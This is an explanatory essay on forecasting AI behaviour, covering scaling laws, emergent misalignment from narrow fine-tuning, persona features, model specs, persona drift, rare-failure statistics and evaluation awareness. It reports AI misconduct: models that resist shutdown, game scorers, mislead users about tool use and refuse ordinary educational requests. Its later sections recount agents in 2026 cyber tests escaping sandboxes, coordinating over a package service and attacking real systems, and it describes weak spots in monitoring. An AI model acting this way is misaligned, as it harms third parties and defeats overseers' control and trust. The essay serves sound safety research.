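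A better model is easier to forecast only if people keep giving it the same tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person one hour, and its successor succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks. Under Ord's original formula, the successor completes 92% of the one-hour tasks, and the best achievable Brier score on them falls from 0.25 to about 0.08. But if users switch to eight-hour tasks, the score returns to 0.25, and each failure wastes much more work.

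### How capability can make behaviour harder to predict

People give more capable agents longer tasks, so small errors have more chances to accumulate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, finds that agents often get most parts of a task right and still fail it. It also suggests that success falls faster with task length than it would at a constant failure rate, because agents rarely notice and undo early mistakes. In Hamilton's analysis of METR's data, however, the failure rate per minute was lower on longer tasks.

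A more capable system also has more ways to respond. A weak coding agent that can't repair a program leaves the fault in place. A stronger agent might repair the fault, replace the faulty component, turn off the feature or edit the tests. If it does each of these equally often and nothing about the job indicates which it will choose, the best guess is right only a quarter of the time, even if the agent has no hidden goal.

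Hägele and colleagues argue that this wider range of possible actions makes it harder to train a system to pursue one objective. They note that systems which reliably do so are a tiny fraction of all possible systems. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, and that training doesn't pick systems at random. One of the paper's authors agreed that nearly every useful property takes hard work to train. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect consistent pursuit of a goal to be harder to train than other useful properties.

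People also use capable systems for tasks where the systems have less of a track record. A firm that trusts an assistant with routine letters may start giving it contracts, without any record of how well it handles them. ADeLe's forecasts were less accurate on new benchmarks, and the drop was larger for o1 than for GPT-4o.

Predictors may not improve as quickly as the systems they forecast. Hägele and colleagues cite studies that found that larger models tend to share mistakes, even when they come from different companies. This should help forecasters who use other models' results to predict a model's behaviour, but it makes one model less useful for checking another's answers.

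An assessor also needs examples of failure to learn from, and a better system produces fewer of them. With a failure rate of 40%, a company can expect to collect 100 failures in 250 tasks, but at 1% it needs 10,000 tasks and has to mark them all.

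## Can developers foresee how training will shape behaviour?

Developers deciding how to train a new model have no record of its behaviour to study, unlike assessors of a finished system. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers use examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant with a particular character. Developers can forecast the average result of pretraining well, particular abilities less well, and changes in character poorly.

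### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

The quantity developers forecast best is loss, the average penalty for a model's next-token predictions. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, the penalty is −ln(p), so a probability of 25% costs 1.39 and one of 90% costs 0.11. Average loss tends to follow a scaling law of this form:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

A scaling law can be written as L = E + A/C^α, where L is the model's loss, C is the amount of computation in training, and E is the loss that would remain however large C became. A and α are constants that developers estimate from small models. Suppose the part of the loss above E falls from 1.00 to 0.80 when computation grows tenfold. The law then predicts 0.64 after another tenfold increase, and the developer can check this before paying for a hundredfold increase.

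A good forecast of average loss may reveal very little about a particular ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses at random among the ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on these tokens. If it learns to add and that loss drops to 0.1, its average loss falls by only 0.0022.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. One of their examples was three-digit addition in GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. In the same year, Wei, Tay and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

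In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. When the three researchers gave GPT-3's arithmetic partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement looked smooth. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities on one large benchmark appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

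The jump is still real for someone who needs the whole sum to be right. But a developer who had tracked p in the small models could have predicted it. This part of the surprise came from what the forecasters measured, because counting only fully correct answers would have revealed almost nothing until late.

### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

Better scoring doesn't remove all the surprises. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which performance falls and then recovers as models grow. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) pooled existing results and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

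Some narrower forecasts have done well. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicted the scores of two Llama 2 models from their training compute and the amount of context in the prompt. Its formula held across a thousandfold range of compute, though only for variants of one model family. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. This helps a developer who is changing only a model's size or design, but it helps less with a new generation of models, because the data usually change too.

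The low success rate of simple trends, 39%, was partly due to the kind of formula used to make the predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its scores earlier in training and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped scaling law. The network also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

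All of these methods forecast a score, not which tasks the model will fail.

### Insecure code and a malicious model

Post-training has produced bigger surprises. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small, specialised dataset. In these examples, users asked for ordinary programming help and received the vulnerable code without any warning.

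The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to these questions. The version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

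The effect depended on the apparent reason for the insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it didn't arise when the training examples contained secure code or when they presented the insecure code as educational.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. The ratings show that the finding went against expert intuition, but they don't measure how well experts can forecast.

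Other researchers soon found the same effect with other data. For the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts outside those subjects, respectively.

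A developer who knows these results would expect trouble from a dataset full of bad advice. Trouble is harder to foresee when nothing in the dataset looks wrong. In an interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans, who led the original research, described adding 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a person's favourite soup and composer, to a model's training data. Even a thorough safety audit would have found nothing to remove, but the facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him.

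### An explanation in terms of characters

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and post-training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. When developers fine-tune the model on insecure code, they strengthen whichever characters would have written that code, along with those characters' other habits.

An idealised calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a helpful assistant would slip a security hole into someone's code without warning 1% of the time, and a malicious character would do so 90% of the time. Each such example multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by 90. If the odds start at 10,000 to 1 against, three examples make them about 73 to 1 in favour. But if a teacher asks for insecure code to show a class, both characters would provide it, so those examples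 do not change the odds. Real training does not follow this calculation so neatly, since GPT-4o still answered most of the questions normally after training on 6,000 examples.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this account inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many simpler features, to look for features that grew stronger after training on bad data. The most important one was also active in pretraining texts that quoted morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models also wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona.

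In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The team looked for the source of these features in a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

If characters come from pretraining text, changing the text should change the characters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misbehaving AI raised them. The scores moved in the direction the researchers had predicted from their theory. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

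### Screening data before training

For data that look harmless, a developer needs some way of measuring which character they will strengthen. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed one in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To find the direction for a trait such as flattery, they had a model answer the same questions under instructions to flatter and instructions not to, averaged its activations in each case and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, v, called a persona vector. They then calculated this for a training dataset:

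ΔP = the mean, over all examples, of (a(y) − a(y′)) · v

Here y is the answer in the training example, y′ is the answer the model gives before fine-tuning, and a is the model's average activations on a given answer. A large positive ΔP means the dataset's answers lie further in the direction of the trait than the model's own, so training on them should strengthen the trait. In two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ΔP predicted well how strongly the trait appeared after fine-tuning. It also identified some harmful examples that a language model had missed when reading the data.

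*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tests a related measure on 20 datasets, with five levels of wrongness in each of four subjects. It scores the raw text of each dataset along several persona directions. Within each subject, the dishonesty score rose with the level of wrongness (median rank correlation 0.80), but no single cut-off separated safe datasets from dangerous ones across subjects. A developer could use the score to choose the better of two versions of a dataset, but not to approve a dataset on an unfamiliar subject. Subtracting the score of the model's own answers, as Chen and colleagues did, may remove some of the differences between subjects.

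The method also requires the developer to choose in advance which traits to check for. A developer who checked a dataset only for flattery and dishonesty would not have learned that training on it would make the model identify as Hitler.

Developers can also look for warning signs after a short trial run. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixes of good and bad examples. Their tests detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature gave an earlier warning, growing noticeably stronger when only 5% of the data was bad and the test score was still zero. However, the team already knew which feature to watch.

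### How well can anyone forecast side effects?

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to predict the side effects of training. They trained three open models to show each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or narcissism, and measured the effect on the other traits. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the actual side effects of fine-tuning on examples.

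| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model to show the trait, without training it | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's prediction | 0.35 |
| Training on neutral data | 0.34 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |
| The effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

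As in Blandfort and Pawar's results, measurements on other models were a better guide than a model's predictions about itself. A developer can therefore learn a good deal by first trying a dataset on an older or smaller model. The third row suggests that much of the change has little to do with the trait the developers wanted. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to move back towards its state before post-training, almost regardless of what the researchers taught it.

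Some side effects were counterintuitive. Training models to be cooperative made all three more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience strengthened their tendency towards self-preservation. The persona account doesn't explain all the side effects. When Hunter and colleagues taught the same traits with rewards instead of examples, the side effects were quite different (a correlation of 0.42). The study ran each training only once, so some of the unexplained variation may be due to chance.

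In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well machine-learning researchers could predict the effects of training data. They used automated searches to build thousands of small datasets that looked ordinary but gave a model one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. They then showed the researchers 64 of these datasets and asked which behaviour each would produce. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have been right in 50%, because most datasets produced several of the behaviours.

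OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials, more often than the researchers, but that figure overstates its skill. About two-thirds of the datasets made the model trained on them resist shutdown, so a forecaster who always predicted resistance would have done slightly better than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often predicted resistance when it failed to identify the behaviour a dataset was built for. It identified that behaviour 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% expected from guessing.

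The searches favoured datasets whose effects were hard to guess, so people would probably do better on ordinary training data. The datasets were also small, with about 150 examples each, and some didn't have the same effect when the team trained on them again. But 72% of the datasets produced their effect in all five other models the team tried, so most of the side effects were not specific to one model.

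Training has also had unforeseen effects on commercial models. Ye and colleagues report that data intended to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest, which Anthropic discovered only after releasing the model. Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, which is more honest. But the training had also covered resistance to hostile agents, and thezvi infers in *Claude Opus 4.8* that removing it is why the newer model is worse at resisting instructions hidden in the material it reads.

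### Written rules and trained judgement

Developers also try to make behaviour predictable by writing down what they want and training models to follow it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies mainly on the model's judgement. It accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but argues that they fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. It keeps absolute rules for a few extreme cases, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. OpenAI's Model Spec has many more specific rules, with worked examples and an order of priority for conflicting instructions. It also leaves room for judgement, for instance by telling models to push back politely when a request is against the user's interests.

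*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a strict safeguard that caused a predictable error. Claude Opus 4 had an additional filter against helping with biological weapons. When a user asked for a plan for studying synthetic biology, an ordinary educational request, the model refused. Anyone who knew how broad the filter was could have expected this.

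In another case from the study, a user in danger asked how to make tools for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, as expected from the Model Spec's safety rules. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe, which was the better response, while others only refused. The judges considered both kinds of answer compliant, so someone who had read the Model Spec could have predicted the refusal but not the useful advice.

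Anthropic also argues against narrow rules by predicting what training on them could do. A model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, may come to treat protecting itself as more important than meeting people's needs. The worry is reasonable because the mechanism is the same as in emergent misalignment, where narrow examples strengthened a broad character. But teaching judgement instead also depends on how training generalises, and Hunter and colleagues' results for cooperation show that teaching a good trait can have bad side effects.

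### Where principles conflict

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the written principles leave open. They took 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, chose 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs. After filtering, they had over 300,000 distinct scenarios.

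Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each scenario. Another model scored every response from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores. For example, if six responses score 5 and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of them did in more than 70,000. These figures don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers designed every scenario to force a choice.

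Models from different companies may disagree simply because the companies want different things. Agreement among models that share a written document is a better test of that document, so the researchers had three models judge the five OpenAI models' responses against the Model Spec. Two of the judges came from Anthropic and Google, but the third, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models being judged.

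| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| All five models comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one does not | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| None of the five complies | 1.1% | 5.1% |

When five responses differ widely, at least one is likely to break a rule, so the second row is expected. The last row is more surprising, because such a wide range of responses should include an acceptable one. Zhang and colleagues found that in some of these cases the principles contradict each other. For example, if a request could serve either research or harm, answering it breaks a safety rule and refusing it breaks the instruction to assume good intentions.

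The judges also often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 judged that a model that provided one had complied with the document, because nothing in the curriculum was false, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that leaving out established science broke the rule on accuracy. Developers can't reliably use the document to predict what a model will do if two other capable models can read all of it and reach opposite verdicts.

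Each model may still behave consistently even when models disagree with one another. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the Model Spec, which tells models to present any point of view on request. The Spec might therefore have led a reader to expect an essay. Seeing one of the models refuse would have been a better guide to how the others would respond.

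### Drift in long conversations

Even when post-training produces the intended character, the model may not stay in it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which a Llama 2 model drifted noticeably from its assigned personality within eight rounds of conversation.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure this drift in three open models. They had each model answer the same questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted its average activations in those roles from its activations as the normal assistant. The difference is a direction from other characters towards the assistant, and a reply's position along it shows how far the model is from its usual character.

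They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant character in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the models in character, while emotional confessions or demands that the models describe their own experience moved them out of it.

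This kind of drift is fairly easy to forecast. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell along the axis. A company could therefore watch for messages that predict drift and take extra care after them, without waiting for the model to behave strangely.

Harm is more difficult to forecast. Across many assigned roles, a model's distance from the assistant role correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with its willingness to answer a harmful question in the next turn. Replies close to the assistant role were very rarely followed by harmful ones, while replies further away were sometimes followed by harmful ones and sometimes not. For example, the "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

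A developer can also limit the drift directly. Lu and colleagues did this by changing the activations, h, as the model runs:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The method sets a minimum position for a model's activations along the axis. If the minimum is 5, activations at 3 move up to 5, and those at 6 stay where they are. In two of the models, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that deliberately assigned the model a harmful role, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The evidence is limited to a few case studies for conversations that drift without anyone intending it. In one of them, Llama 3.3 70B gradually came to encourage a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and limiting its activations made its replies safer.

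## Can rare and serious failures be foreseen before release?

Before release, developers run a new system on thousands of tasks, which is usually enough to reveal its common failures. Rare failures can go undetected in these tests and still occur many times once millions of people use the system.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

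(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system passes n tests with no failures and n is large, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 tests, that bound is about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses, that rate would produce about 30,000 failures.

The true failure rate may be much lower than the upper bound, but passing every test doesn't establish that. A system that fails once in every 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and it would fail about 10,000 times in 100 million uses. A developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure to lower the upper bound to one failure in 100 million uses.

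The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the system will meet in use, that they are independent, and that the grader detects every failure. Ten slightly different versions of each of 1,000 requests may provide little more evidence than the 1,000 requests alone, in which case the bound is closer to 3 in 1,000.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only whether a system failed doesn't show how close it came to failing. Because a model picks its words at random, it may refuse a dangerous request on one attempt but comply once in a thousand attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of compliance the request's elicitation probability and uses it to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. The paper estimates this probability by sampling many answers to the same request, or by calculating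 it from the model's token probabilities.

Their method uses only the most failure-prone requests in a small sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that just one request in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n:

−ln Q(n) = K × n^(−c)

The researchers estimate the constants K and c from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 0.01% and one in 1,000 reaches 0.1%. As n grew tenfold, −ln Q fell by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, one request in 10,000 will reach about 0.6%, and one in 100,000 about 2%. The developer probably saw no failures in the test, but can expect the worst of 100,000 requests to get a harmful answer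 about once in 50 attempts.

Small risks also add up across many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 requests and checked them against tens of thousands of others. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were.

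The forecasts' average error across all sample sizes was a factor of about 50 on a logarithmic scale. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was still less than two percentage points.

A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the worst ten, had larger errors. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure the developer.

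Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would get such an answer on more than half of attempts.

They also forecast whether ordinary instructions from a business customer, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. When no instructions in the sample had done so, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

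The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, but 100 million uses would be 10,000 times as many as 10,000 tests. The researchers also drew the tests and the deployments from the same pool of requests, so they didn't measure what happens when attackers adapt or people find new uses. Nobody can measure how close a model comes to a behaviour until someone has thought of that behaviour and worked out how to detect it.

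### When tests don't resemble use

Both the testing bound and Jones and colleagues' forecasts are less reliable under distribution shift, when the prompts used for testing differ from those the model receives after release. Developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult or have caused trouble before, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. People also find new uses for a more capable model, and the developer has no past prompts from those uses to test it with.

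Evaluation awareness can mislead testers even when the tasks are realistic. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99% of tests. Then only 100 of 10,000 tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use. If no failures are seen, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shows signs of this awareness. In the table, scheming tests check for covert or deceptive behaviour, and reward-hacking tests check whether the model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The software repairs come from SWE-bench, an ordinary test of ability.

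| Sign of awareness | Real use | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the run as a test | 5.4% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| The model reasons about how it will be judged | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

The separate copy relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Its near-perfect record shows that GPT-5.2 can identify a test when asked, but the model may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. The other two rows are better evidence of whether it does, though they miss any awareness that the model doesn't express in its reasoning. None of the rows measures how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the worst case above remains hypothetical.

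### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI try to make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying information and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks that reply for specific kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a particular fault is the forecast of how often that fault will occur after release. OpenAI can later run the same checks on the new model's real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

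When the team replayed conversations with GPT-5.2, the separate copy classified 5.1% of the replays as tests, close to the 5.4% of real conversations it classified that way. In 0.08% of the replays, the model reasoned about how it would be judged.

For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 faults, from sexual content to deceiving users about tools. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Replays correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common in 12 of 13 comparable cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, were right in seven.

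Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster could also get a high correlation by knowing only that some faults are much more common than others in every model. A stricter test is whether replays predict better than assuming that each fault will be as common as it was in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replays beat this assumption on 11 of the 20 faults and had no overall advantage. Among the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays did better on eight. Developers most want to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell beforehand which faults will change that much.

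The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the replay software and ChatGPT. The team estimates that with a perfect copy of the real environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

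Replays can also reveal faults that nobody has thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that an automated review of replays would have caught it before release. But this is only one example, the fault was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when they tried the review.

A replay is unlikely to reveal much rarer faults. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The team set its threshold for detecting a new fault at about 3 in 100,000, and a fault just below that rate would occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million replies.

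Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough for outsiders to check roughly which faults are common.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent acts on files, websites and other programs. If an unreleased model could use the real ones, the test might cause the harm the developer was trying to forecast. For coding work by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the result of each action, and gave that model access to copies of the code and records of past results. Given one real and one simulated run, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time,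 almost exactly as often as random guessing would.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the agents in a supposedly sealed environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

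OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used the package service as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had good reason to expect cheating. It had studied reward hacking for a decade, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some of the tasks might be impossible. More specific signs appeared in May. Agents in training left requests for missing files in the package service, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed this around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face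 breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI was testing what its agents could do, not whether they would stay within bounds. Until after the incident, it had no test of how readily they attack systems outside their task. It had also focused on monitoring the reasoning of agents that staff used for coding, and paid less attention to research runs. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

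The company did not expect the agents to communicate or to find the flaws that let them out. On 5 and 6 July it closed the routes it had discovered, and on 7 July it resumed cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents had reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board.

The agents' purpose would also have been hard to guess. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. They already knew how to generate the correct answers but reasoned that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, the scorer made no such check. Predicting this attack in detail would have required predicting that the agents would be wrong about the scorer.

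METR's account also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to review and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response.

Even so, a forecaster could have narrowed down which runs were likely to cause trouble. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the discussions.

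The message board also made the runs dependent on one another, whereas the testing bound assumes they are independent. If each of 10,000 isolated agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so, and the expected number of escapes is one. If an agent that finds a way out can tell the others, one discovery may lead to hundreds of escapes.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether the misbehaviour emerged suddenly. In this case, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that attempts to cheat and to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training, which suggests that the misbehaviour built up gradually. Someone measuring those rates at the time might have seen the trend.

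### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that provided the test environment had left the connection open. The earliest case dated from April, and neither company had noticed.

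A random check of 10,000 of the runs would have had a 64% chance of missing all six cases. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from tests like these, after the tests had finished.

In these runs, evaluation awareness failed in the opposite direction, because the models mistook real systems for part of a test. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and reasoned that publishing a malicious software package there would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the systems' date was in 2026, and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but continued its attack, while a newer research model stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases can't establish whether newer models behave better.

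At first, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to a failure of the test set-up than of alignment. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning, which may have helped them keep believing they were in a simulation, and their willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

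The tests measured hacking ability. Anthropic had begun a major effort to improve its security in April but had overlooked tests run by outside partners, so it was unprepared for the open connection. The people who designed one of the tests also hadn't realised that their fictional target had the same name as a real website.

Anthropic's second post also mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August. During one of the Institute's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5, again without its usual safeguards, took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken belief that the environment was sealed can't explain what happened. The model misused access that it was allowed to have. Anthropic attributes this incident to the same two faults in the model, both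 of which it had warned about.

Anthropic has since tried to reproduce this type of failure safely. It trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. None of the released models Anthropic ran through the same simulations misbehaved to the same degree. Simulations can therefore reveal this type of failure, but the people who designed these already knew what to look for. Good behaviour in a simulation is also weak evidence about real use if the model can recognise the simulation.

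### Foreseeing the type of failure but not its form

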